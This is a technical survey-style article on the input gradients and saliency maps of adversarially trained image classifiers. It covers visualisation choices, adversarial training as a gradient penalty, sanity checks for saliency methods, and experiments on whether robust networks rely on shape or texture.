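# Interpretable input gradients and saliency maps of adversarially robust image classifiers

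## Input gradients, saliency maps and adversarial training

An image classifier, nowadays nearly always a neural network, assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes such as "panda" or "tabby cat". Its input gradient is the list of derivatives of its output with respect to every pixel value. The derivative for each pixel measures how fast the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Researchers draw this list as an image, called a saliency map, to try to see which parts of the picture the classifier relies on. For an ordinary network, the map mostly looks like static. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues showed in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that for a network trained to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to its input, the map tends to show a recognisable outline of the object. Researchers have since argued about why this happens and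 whether the clearer map also shows more accurately how the network classifies the picture.

### From pixels to a loss

A colour image enters the network as a list of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 numbers. These pass through a series of layers. A typical layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and then applies a non-linear function, most often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class.

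*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) describes the rest of the standard setup. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the class with the highest probability is the prediction. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss averaged over many labelled images. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is.

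Each of these outputs has its own input gradient. If z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the three logits and the first class is correct, the chain rule gives the gradient of the loss as −0.33∇z₁ + 0.24∇z₂ + 0.09∇z₃. This gradient contrasts the correct class with the other two, giving more weight to the likelier of them. The gradient of the correct class's probability is the same vector multiplied by −0.67, so after rescaling it yields the same picture with the signs reversed. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) argues for starting from the probability because its gradient is a weighted comparison of classes, which the gradient of a single logit cannot provide.

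The first saliency maps of deep image classifiers used the gradient of a class's logit, its score before softmax. In a related experiment, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) synthesised images that maximise a class's logit rather than its probability, because the probability can rise merely through a fall in the other classes' scores. However, *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) pointed out that logit gradients can change without any change in the classifier's probabilities. If the same function g(x) is added to every logit, softmax cancels it, so the probabilities, the loss and the loss gradient stay the same, but every logit gradient changes by ∇g. Since g is arbitrary, so is the resulting saliency map. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*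 (2023) made such a change to VGG19, a well-known image network. This badly distorted the heatmaps computed from the logits but did not change those computed from the probabilities. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a contrived network, but the argument shows that a classifier's decisions do not determine its logit gradients. Tsipras and colleagues drew the loss gradient, which this manipulation does not affect.

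### Turning a gradient into a picture

The case for treating a gradient as a measure of importance comes from linear models. If a class score is a weighted sum of pixel values, the size of a pixel's weight is a fair measure of how much that pixel matters. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but Simonyan and colleagues approximated it near a given image with its first-order Taylor expansion, a linear function whose weights are the components of the gradient. One backward pass through the network computes all of them. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still defines saliency maps this way and notes that raw maps tend to be noisy.

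The gradient has positive and negative values, three colour channels and no natural brightness scale, so anyone drawing a saliency map has to choose how to handle the signs, combine the channels and set the brightness. Simonyan and colleagues took absolute values and kept the largest of the three channels at each pixel. A pixel with derivatives of 0.5 in red, −0.5 in green and 0 in blue then scores 0.5. If they had added the signed values instead, the pixel would have scored 0 and appeared black.

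Taking absolute values merges evidence for a class with evidence against it. For that reason, Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues left such maps out of their comparison in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). Llorente, Boal and Sánchez-Úbeda (2023), in *A matter of attitude*, report that the sign, together with the influence of the other classes, helps to identify the pixels that a network depends on. Whether the sign can be interpreted depends on the images. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, note that the handwritten digits in MNIST are always white, so a positive derivative always means the same thing. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they got clearer pictures from absolute values. They guess that this is because a dark ball on a bright background gives negative derivatives where a white ball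 on a dark one gives positive ones.

Brightness scaling also affects how a map looks, because a few pixels usually have derivatives far above the rest. If four pixels have values 1, 2, 3 and 100, dividing by the largest makes the first three practically black, while capping the values at 3 first gives 0.33, 0.67, 1 and 1. Smilkov and colleagues capped at the 99th percentile and warned that without this step a map may be almost entirely black. Tsipras and colleagues clipped their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet gradients at three standard deviations from the mean and rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1. A derivative of zero then usually appears mid-grey, whereas it would be black in an absolute-value map. For MNIST they coloured positive regions blue and negative ones red.

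*Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) treats both the lower and upper cut-offs as factors that may influence how people perceive a map. Values below the lower cut-off become 0, values above the upper one become 1, and those in between are scaled linearly. Raising the lower cut-off therefore removes faint speckle even though the network is unchanged. *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) counts such post-processing, along with the choice of output, among the confounding factors in any comparison of attribution methods. Comparisons between two networks should likewise use the same display rule for both. Rescaling each map separately also discards the overall size of the gradient, so multiplying every derivative by ten leaves the picture unchanged.

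Smilkov and colleagues left partly open why raw maps are noisy. The scattered pixels may be central to the network's decisions. The derivative may instead be a poor measure of importance, because a feature can matter a great deal and still have a small derivative once the score has levelled off. Another possibility is that the noise comes from rapid changes in the derivatives. As evidence, they followed the derivatives at one pixel along a short path between two images that look identical to a person, and found that the derivatives varied sharply.

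SmoothGrad averages the maps of many copies of the image with random noise added. About 50 copies, with noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range, worked well. Integrated gradients addresses the levelling-off problem by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image, often black, to the actual image, and multiplying the result by the difference between the two images. Gradient-times-input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value.

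Multiplying the gradient by the image makes maps sharper, but some of that sharpness may come from the image itself. An edge in the image can produce an edge in the map where the gradient has none, and a black pixel with the value 0 is always zero in the map, even if the object is a black ball. The map can also depend on how pixel values are encoded. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) compared two networks that compute the same function of the same MNIST images, one with pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other with values from −1 to 0. Gradient-times-input and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gave different maps for the two networks, while the raw gradients were the same.

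All three methods change the map without changing the network. Smilkov and colleagues also trained a network on images with added random noise and found that its maps were sharper. They suggested trying a direct penalty on the size of the derivatives. Adversarial training, which came out of security research, is roughly equivalent to such a penalty.

### Adversarial training and the size of the gradient

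An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ to an image x, chosen to make the classifier mislabel it. Most networks are robust to a good deal of random noise. But for virtually any image that a network classifies correctly, some perturbation too faint for a person to notice changes the prediction, as Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe.

A perturbation counts as small if its norm is at most a chosen budget, ε. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the perturbation's Euclidean length. With pixel values between 0 and 1, Tsipras and colleagues used budgets of 4/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.314 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10. The ℓ∞ budget allows all 3,072 values in an image to change by up to 4/255 at once. The ℓ2 budget allows a change of about 1.4/255 to every value, or about 80/255 to one value if the others stay the same.

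Adversarial training looks for network weights θ that keep the loss low even after the worst perturbation within the budget:

min over θ of the average over training pairs (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

The inner maximisation cannot be solved exactly for a deep network. Tsipras and colleagues approximate the solution with projected gradient descent, which starts from a random perturbation, repeatedly takes small steps that raise the loss, and moves the perturbation back within the budget whenever it exceeds it. Training then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images, and repeats the cycle with fresh perturbations. A robust model is a network trained this way, while a standard model is trained only on unaltered images.

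*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) connects this procedure with the input gradient through a short calculation. Let g be the gradient of the loss L at x. For a small perturbation δ, L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ, where g·δ is the sum of each derivative times the change to its pixel. The worst perturbation makes this sum as large as the budget permits.

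Under an ℓ∞ budget every pixel value may move by ε independently of the others. The best choice moves each of them by the full amount in the direction of its derivative's sign, and the loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives, which is the ℓ1 norm of g. Under an ℓ2 budget, the sum is largest when δ points in the same direction as g, and the rise is ε times the Euclidean length of g. In general,

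worst-case loss ≈ L(x) + ε‖g‖*

where ‖g‖*, the dual norm, is the largest value that g·δ can take when δ has norm 1. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, and ℓ2 is its own dual.

If the loss has gradient (3, 4) at a two-pixel image, the worst ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε is (ε, ε), which raises the loss by 3ε + 4ε = 7ε. The worst ℓ2 perturbation of size ε is (0.6ε, 0.8ε), which raises it by 1.8ε + 3.2ε = 5ε. The ℓ∞ increase is larger because the same ε allows a larger change, not because ℓ∞ perturbations are inherently more harmful. The perturbation (ε, ε) has a Euclidean length of about 1.41ε, and an ℓ2 perturbation of that length could raise the loss by 7.07ε. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues scale ε in this way when they compare norms.

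If each pixel in the same example moves up or down by ε at random, rather than in the adversarial direction, the loss changes by 7ε, ε, −ε or −7ε with equal probability, so the average change is zero. With thousands of pixels, the effects of random changes mostly cancel, while those of adversarial changes all increase the loss.

So for small budgets, adversarial training is roughly ordinary training plus a penalty of ε times the average dual norm of the input gradient. If half the training images are clean and half perturbed, the weight of the penalty is ε/2. With the ℓ2 norm, this gives double backpropagation, which Drucker and LeCun proposed in 1991 to improve accuracy on new images. The approximation becomes exact only as ε approaches zero. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that it matched their measurements closely, but there is less reason to trust a linear approximation over the ℓ∞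 budget of 0.3 that Tsipras and colleagues used on MNIST, which is nearly a third of the brightness range. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem for networks with one hidden layer in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*. They study a training problem closely related to the adversarial one and show that, as the data and the hidden layer grow and the budget shrinks at a suitable rate, its solutions approach a classifier of optimal accuracy that also minimises the sum of the average dual norm of its gradient and a measure of the network's complexity.

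This explains why adversarial training shrinks the gradient, but not why the gradient should look like the object. The gradients (3, 4), (4, 3) and (−3, 4) all incur the same penalty, because the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms don't depend on the positions or signs of the derivatives. Shuffling the pixels of a map that outlines a dog would produce noise with the same norms. Shrinking every derivative by the same factor would not change the displayed map, because the display rescales it. Lunk and colleagues note that adversarial training has no explicit objective for interpretability, so the outline must come from the penalty acting together with the need to classify real photographs correctly.

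Srinivas and Fleuret offer one possible candidate for the missing step. A classifier's logits can be read as an implicit model of what images of each class look like, in which a higher logit means a more typical image. The logit gradient then points towards more typical images of the class, and if the implicit model is good, the changes it indicates will tend to follow the object. Srinivas and Fleuret trained networks to bring the implicit model closer to the real distribution of images. This produced more structured gradients, but accuracy on CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes, fell from 78.0 to 72.2 per cent. They conjectured that adversarial training has a similar effect, but left this for others to test.

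### Clear pictures and faithful ones

A saliency map is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model uses, whether or not it looks right to a person. Guided backpropagation is the best-known example of a method whose maps are easy to read but not very faithful. In an ordinary backward pass, a derivative passes back through a ReLU only if that unit was active for the image. Guided backpropagation also discards negative derivatives at each ReLU, which produces very sharp maps.

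Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explained the sharpness of guided backpropagation maps in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They began with a small, untrained convolutional network with random weights, whose filters each respond to a pattern in small patches of the image. They proved that, with enough filters, the guided map of any logit is approximately the input image, while the true gradient is approximately random noise. A filter contributes to the map at a patch only if it responded positively there, and random filters selected this way point, on average, in the direction of the patch. Guided backpropagation keeps only the positive weights from the layer above, so the contributions add up to a copy of the patch. In the true gradient, those weights are negative as often as positive, so the copies cancel.

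Guided backpropagation still partly recovers the input image after training. The learned filters block some patches, mainly plain background, which makes the picture look even cleaner. In a trained VGG-16 network, Nie and colleagues found that the guided map was nearly the same whichever class's logit they started from. Averaged over 10,000 ImageNet images, the distance between the maps for two randomly chosen classes was much larger for the raw gradient than for guided backpropagation. They also perturbed a picture of a panda until the network labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The raw gradient map, though noisier, changed considerably, while the guided map hardly changed.

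This account does not directly apply to robust models, whose maps come from the true gradient with no rule added to the backward pass. It still means that sharpness alone cannot be taken as evidence.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned the suspicion into two general tests. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the maps before and after. Second, they trained a network on randomly permuted labels until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. A map that hardly changes is of little use for finding out what the network learned. The raw gradient passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, and its maps stayed the same however much of the network they randomised.

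The results for integrated gradients and gradient-times-input depended on how the maps were displayed. With absolute values, a bird was still visible in the map after several blocks of the network had been randomized, and the ranking of the pixels remained similar. With signs kept, the correlation with the original map dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Both methods multiply gradients by the image or something close to it, and an image multiplied by noise still looks like the image. Adebayo and colleagues also found that the maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a classical image filter that involves no trained model. This weakens the case for treating a map's agreement with the object's edges as a sign that it explains the classifier.

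Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the outcome depends on the images. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a good map of a trained network and a map of a random one might both highlight the digit, and their similarity would not show that the method is faulty. They built tasks that avoid this problem. In one, each picture joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso's side determined the label. Both the raw gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted only the relevant photograph when the network was trained, and both photographs when it was random. So guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned. This is consistent with the account of Nie and colleagues, in which trained filters determine which image patches appear in the map, and it does not contradict their observation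 that the guided maps for different classes in one network are almost identical.

The objection limits what the randomisation tests can establish. Yona and Greenfeld regard passing them as a necessary condition, but possibly one too weak to distinguish the methods in use. A map may change whenever the weights change and still rank the pixels in the wrong order. To check the order, researchers have to delete the pixels that a map ranks highest and measure how much accuracy falls, as in the remove-and-retrain test.

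## The first visual comparisons of standard and robust gradients, 2018

### A direct penalty on the input gradient

SmoothGrad averages away the noise in a trained network's saliency map. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, objected that this may hide a real fault, since a map that leaves background pixels dark is misleading if the network is sensitive to them. They preferred to train the network itself to have a smooth gradient, which they expected would make it easier to interpret and harder to fool. Their paper appeared at the AAAI conference in 2018, the year Tsipras and colleagues released their own pictures.

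For each training image, Ross and Doshi-Velez add the squared Euclidean length of the loss gradient to the loss:

L(x, y; θ) + λ‖∇ₓL(x, y; θ)‖₂²

The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty. This method is the double backpropagation of Drucker and LeCun, with cross-entropy in place of their quadratic loss. Unlike the penalty implied by ℓ2 adversarial training, this one squares the gradient's length. Halving a gradient of length 10 lowers the squared penalty by 75λ, while halving one of length 1 lowers it by only 0.75λ, so the penalty mostly affects images where the loss is steepest. Ross and Doshi-Velez tried a range of values for λ and, among those that kept the network at least 97 per cent as accurate on ordinary images, chose the one that gave the best accuracy on adversarial images made to fool other networks.

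They used three datasets of small greyscale images: MNIST, the Street View House Numbers (SVHN), which are photographs of digits on buildings, and notMNIST, which contains letters in many typefaces. On each they compared four versions of one small convolutional network. The first had no defence. The second used distillation, in which a network learns from the softened class probabilities of an earlier copy. The third used a simple form of adversarial training, which changed every pixel by 0.3 in a single step, in the direction of its derivative's sign, and averaged the loss on the changed images with the loss on the clean ones. The fourth had the gradient penalty.

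Ross and Doshi-Velez drew the gradient of minus the average log-probability of all the classes. This quantity is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability, and it rises as the prediction becomes more certain. The map therefore shows where brightening or darkening a pixel would make the network more certain. The penalised networks had smoother maps, which Ross and Doshi-Velez found more intuitive, though they wrote that they could make no quantitative claims. The maps of the adversarially trained networks looked only slightly clearer than those of the undefended ones. They concluded, subject to a larger study, that adversarial training does not make networks more interpretable.

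That conclusion did not last, and their own measurements suggest why. The gradients of their adversarially trained networks were about as large as those of the undefended networks, whereas adversarial training that works like a gradient penalty should have shrunk them. A single step of 0.3 checks the loss at only one fairly distant point, and a network can have a low loss there while its gradient at the original image remains large. The many small steps of projected gradient descent, which Tsipras and colleagues used, make this less likely. This explanation is only plausible, because neither paper varied the number of steps on its own.

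Ross and Doshi-Velez also ran a pilot study in which 11 people judged digits altered by adversarial attacks, rather than saliency maps. The attacks use the input gradient to decide which pixels to change, so if the gradient follows the shapes of digits, an attack should turn one digit into a passable version of another. On MNIST, the attack changed one or two pixels at a time until the network predicted a chosen target digit. On SVHN, it took repeated small steps towards the target.

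Each person saw 30 altered images, covering ten original digits and three networks. Every image had succeeded in producing the target label. Without being told the original digit, the participants typed the label that they thought a reasonable classifier would most plausibly give, and then the second most plausible. They could also answer that no label fitted. The results were as follows:

| Judgement | Undefended network | Distilled network | Network with gradient penalty |
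|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: person chose the target | 2.0% | 0.0% | 16.4% |
| MNIST: mistake reasonable | 26.0% | 23.5% | 41.8% |
| SVHN: person chose the target | 40.0% | 1.7% | 46.3% |
| SVHN: mistake reasonable | 63.3% | 25.4% | 81.5% |

A mistake counted as reasonable if the participant rated the target plausible or could not recognise the image as any digit. The second condition is generous, because a network gets credit even when the attack only ruins the image. The differences in reasonable mistakes between the undefended and penalised networks were not significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.07 on MNIST and 0.08 on SVHN). In written comments on larger grids of MNIST images, every participant who responded described the penalised network's images as clearly different, and in the discussion one called its changes "more intentional".

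The pilot study included no adversarially trained network. Unlike those in the main accuracy tests, its penalised networks had a penalty on the gradient of the certainty measure described above, and they were trained for less time. The pilot gives some support to the idea that a gradient penalty makes a network's errors easier to understand, but it did not test whether the penalty makes the gradient maps easier for people to understand.

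### Gradient pictures on three datasets

Tsipras and colleagues moved from digits and letters to colour photographs, and trained robust networks with two kinds of perturbation. Their third dataset, Restricted ImageNet, groups some of ImageNet's thousand classes into broad animal categories such as dog, bird and insect, because adversarial training on the full set was much harder. For photographs they used ResNets, which are deep convolutional networks with shortcut connections that add a block's input to its output.

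| Dataset | Network | ℓ∞ budget | ℓ2 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | small convolutional network | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 4/255 | 0.314 |
| Restricted ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 0.005 | 1 |

They then computed the loss gradient of the standard and robust networks on the same images. They clipped and rescaled the gradients for display but did not process them in any other way. The standard networks' gradients look like noise. In the robust networks' gradients, the strongest values tend to fall on the edges and other visible features of the object. Because rescaling hides the gradients' overall size, the images can only be compared by pattern.

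The networks with clearer maps were less accurate on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, with the ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, ordinary accuracy fell from 92.2 to 86.5 per cent, while accuracy on adversarial images with the same budget rose from 0.1 to 57.8 per cent. On MNIST, with the budget of 0.3, ordinary accuracy fell only from 99.3 to 97.4 per cent, and adversarial accuracy rose from zero to 89.9 per cent.

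The figure is less useful for comparing the two norms, because their budgets allow changes of very different sizes. Changing each of MNIST's 784 pixels by the full ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 0.3 × √784 = 8.4, more than five times the ℓ2 budget of 1.5. Any visual difference between the two robust networks' gradients could come from the norm, the size of the budget or both.

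The evidence was a main figure with a few selected images and an appendix figure with ten randomly chosen samples. Random selection makes it less likely that the effect appears only in favourable cases. But Tsipras and colleagues did not measure how well the maps matched the objects, as later studies of edges did, or ask people to rate maps without knowing which network produced them. They described the experiments as "only exploratory" and called for deeper investigation.

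Adversarial images made with much larger budgets also came to resemble another class for the robust networks. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found the same effect with randomised smoothing, which averages a network's predictions over noisy copies of the image. The visual contrast between standard and robust gradients also appears in other kinds of picture. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) examines attacks that try to reconstruct a person's face from a face classifier. The gradients these attacks obtain from adversarially trained networks trace the eyes, nose, mouth and contours of the face.

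### One strong feature and ten thousand weak ones

To explain why standard and robust networks rely on different features, Tsipras and colleagues analysed an artificial task with two equally likely classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has one strong feature, x₁, which equals y with probability 0.7 and −y with probability 0.3. It also has d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

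With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the class 51.2 per cent of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Its sign is wrong only if noise shifts it more than three standard deviations towards the other class, so a classifier that uses this average is right 99.87 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for one that uses only the strong feature.

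An adversary who can change every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06 can subtract 0.06y from each weak feature, which moves its mean from 0.03y to −0.03y. The weak features then have the same distribution as in the opposite class, and the averaging classifier's accuracy drops to 0.13 per cent. A change of only η would move the mean to zero and reduce the classifier to guessing. A change of 0.06 can move the strong feature from 1 to 0.94 but cannot reverse its sign.

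Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with accuracy of at least 1 − δ on clean data has accuracy of at most 7δ/3 against an ℓ∞ adversary with a budget of 2η or more. A classifier that is 99 per cent accurate on clean data is therefore at most about 2.3 per cent accurate under this attack.

Adversarial training with this budget makes a linear classifier drop the weak features. The score is a weighted sum w·x, so the dual-norm formula for the worst perturbation is exact, and the adversary can reduce the score in favour of the correct class by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. A unit of weight on a weak feature adds 0.03 to that score on average but lets the adversary subtract 0.06. A unit on the strong feature adds 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average, and the adversary can still subtract only 0.06. The robust classifier therefore puts all its weight on x₁, which makes it 70 per cent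 accurate both on clean data and under any attack with a budget below 1.

Tsipras and colleagues used the model to explain the loss of accuracy, and treating its two classifiers' gradients as saliency maps is only an illustration. The gradient of a linear score is its weight vector. The averaging classifier's weights are 0 on the strong feature and 1/10,000 on each weak one, so its map is spread evenly over the weak features. The robust classifier's map is nonzero only at the strong feature.

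Tsipras and colleagues wrote down the averaging classifier by hand as a convenient example. Their theorem about a trained standard classifier, a support vector machine, requires η to be at least 4/√d, which is 0.04 here. With η = 0.03, the most accurate classifier possible would also make some use of the strong feature. By Bayes' rule, its weights are ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 for the strong feature and 2η = 0.06 for each weak one. The strong feature would then be the brightest point in this classifier's map too, about 14 times as bright as any other, even though the weak features together determine nearly every prediction. So a map with one bright point and many faint ones may come from a classifier that depends mainly on the features shown faintly.

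The features in this model have no positions, so it can explain why a robust map concentrates on a few features but not why those features form an outline. Tsipras and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to tell 5 from 7 in MNIST, where each weight corresponds to a pixel and the weights can be viewed as an image. The standard classifier gave weight even to background pixels with almost no correlation with the class. The robust one, trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, ignored every pixel whose correlation fell below a threshold set by the budget, and the sum of its absolute weights was 13.7 instead of 41.1. Because a linear classifier has the same gradient at every image, these weights show which pixels separate 5s from 7s in general but cannot trace the digit in a particular image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had already printed the weights of normally and adversarially trained MNIST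 networks side by side in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014).

### Whether shared invariance explains the outlines

Small changes to a picture's pixels do not change what people see in it, and an adversarially trained network is stable under the same changes. Tsipras and colleagues also argued that this shared invariance is why the network's features and gradients look meaningful to people. They suggested that a better choice of permitted perturbations could make the gradients even more human-like.

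Stability under small changes limits the size of the gradient but does not determine where it is largest. In a set of photographs where every dog stands on grass and every cat on carpet, a classifier that measures average greenness would hardly respond to a change of 4/255 per pixel, because grass and carpet differ by far more than that. A person would hardly respond to the change either. But the classifier's gradient would be spread evenly over the whole picture, with no trace of the dog. A classifier that gave every picture the same label would be even more stable, and its gradient would be zero.

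Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, argue that the classification loss is the missing part of the explanation. They adopt the common assumption that natural images lie on a surface, called the data manifold, with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixels. A small step along the surface leads to another plausible image, while a step off it adds something more like static. A gradient penalty applies equally to the parts of the gradient along and off the surface, because the squared length of the gradient is the sum of their squared lengths. But the network can't tell the classes apart without the part along the surface, so shrinking that part raises the classification loss, while shrinking the other part does not. If the gradient is (3, 4) and real images vary only in the first coordinate, training can remove the second component,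 cutting the squared length from 25 to 9 without changing the prediction for any real image.

Srinivas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of robust training, including a gradient penalty, at increasing strengths. At first the networks became less sensitive to changes off the surface, while their sensitivity along it stayed about the same. Their gradients also began to look more like those of a diffusion model, an image generator that estimates which changes would make a picture more typical. With still stronger training, sensitivity along the surface fell too, and both accuracy and the resemblance declined. This suggests that invariance is not the whole explanation, because if it were, the most invariant networks should have had the most recognisable gradients. Srinivas and colleagues have no rigorous proof that robust training must behave this way, and they had to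 estimate the surface with another neural network.

Whether people ignore the permitted changes also depends on the budget. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for permitted changes to MNIST digits that would alter the label people gave. For each of 100 digits, they searched for the closest digit of another class, allowing transformations such as small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the original within the budget. They counted an alteration as successful when at least about 70 per cent of the human labellers agreed on a new label. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, which Tsipras and colleagues used, 21 per cent of the alterations succeeded, or 26 per cent when the researchers made them by hand. With a budget of 0.4, the figures were 37 and 88 per cent. A network whose label stays the same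 under every change of up to 0.3 is therefore more invariant than people are, so invariance shared with people cannot fully explain its MNIST maps.

The premise is more likely to hold for photographs, where the training budgets are much smaller. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) found that perturbations designed with robust networks strongly disrupt people's category judgements, but it allowed perturbations with a norm of up to 30, whereas Tsipras and colleagues trained on Restricted ImageNet with an ℓ2 budget of 1.

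Even when people and a network both ignore small changes to natural images, they may classify other images very differently. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each designed so that two of four robust ImageNet classifiers would label it differently. They asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each network matched people's choices between 48.6 and 51.3 per cent of the time. The average had to be 50 per cent because the two networks compared on each picture always gave opposite answers, but one network could have matched people much more often than the others, and none did.

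Seventeen other robust networks, which were not used to make the pictures, provide a fairer comparison. They agreed with individual people 67.3 per cent of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3 per cent of the time. Reznik and colleagues found no sign that the more robust of these networks agreed more closely with people. They point out that adversarial training constrains predictions only very close to natural images. The experiment compared labels, not gradients, so it does not contradict the gradient pictures of Tsipras and colleagues, but it counts against treating those pictures as a sign that robust networks classify images as people do.

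## Measuring whether robust gradients follow edges and shapes, 2019 and 2024

### Pictures without their texture or shape

Tsipras and colleagues showed that the gradients of robust networks look like outlines, but not that the networks depend on outlines. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether they do by destroying either the texture or the shape in test pictures and counting how many the networks still classified correctly. Geirhos and colleagues had claimed that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet recognise objects mainly by local texture, whereas people use shape, and Zhang and Zhu asked whether adversarial training changes this.

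They used CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet (200 classes of 64 × 64 pictures) and Caltech-256 (30,607 larger photographs in 257 categories). On each dataset they trained 11 versions of ResNet-18, a small residual network. Nine were adversarially trained, with various norms, budgets and attacks, and one was a standard network. The last was trained only on clean images and deliberately underfitted, so that its accuracy was close to that of the robust networks. It served as a control because adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy, so a robust network might react differently to distorted pictures merely because it is a weaker classifier.

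Zhang and Zhu made their saliency maps by taking the gradient of a class's log-probability and averaging it over 100 noisy copies of the image, a method called SmoothGrad. The robust networks' maps were sparser than the standard networks' and concentrated on the contours of objects, even in pictures with altered textures. The averaging is unlikely to have created this difference. *The Scissors Effect* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) found that averaging over randomly resized copies reduces the variance of noisy gradients, but that robust networks have little noise to remove. SmoothGrad should therefore improve the standard networks' maps more and narrow the difference, and Zhang and Zhu's unsmoothed maps do differ more.

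They then distorted the test pictures in three ways. Stylising repaints a photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which replaces most of the texture but keeps the overall layout. Saturation pushes each pixel value v, between 0 and 1, towards the nearer end of the range:

new value = ½ + ½ · sign(2v − 1) · |2v − 1|^(2/p)

At p = 2 the picture is unchanged. A pixel value of 0.6 becomes 0.83 at p = 8 and 0.998 at p = 1024, where the picture is almost pure black and white. Raising p removes fine shading but keeps contours. Patch-shuffling instead cuts the picture into a grid and rearranges the pieces at random, which breaks up the outline but keeps the texture inside each piece.

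The table gives Caltech-256 results as percentages. The first row is ordinary accuracy. The other rows count only pictures that the network classified correctly before they were distorted.

| Test pictures | Standard | Underfitted | Robust, ℓ∞ budget 1/255 | Robust, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 83.3 | 69.0 | 79.1 | 66.4 |
| Stylised | 16.8 | 9.8 | 22.1 | 19.8 |
| Saturated, p = 1024 | 20.0 | 23.1 | 34.8 | 51.9 |
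| Shuffled, 2 × 2 | 84.8 | 75.6 | 78.1 | 58.1 |
| Shuffled, 4 × 4 | 51.5 | 33.4 | 35.0 | 20.1 |
| Shuffled, 8 × 8 | 10.8 | 6.0 | 8.4 | 7.7 |

The robust networks scored higher than the standard network on stylised pictures, which disrupt texture, and lower on shuffled pictures, which disrupt shape. With pictures shuffled in 4 × 4 pieces, the robust network with the smallest budget scored 35.0 per cent and the underfitted control scored 33.4, so lower accuracy alone could account for that drop. It cannot account for the 20.1 per cent scored by the robust network with the largest budget. On Tiny ImageNet the gain on stylised pictures was larger, from 7.3 per cent for the standard network to 18.8 for the robust one with a budget of 8/255, while the underfitted network scored 7.2.

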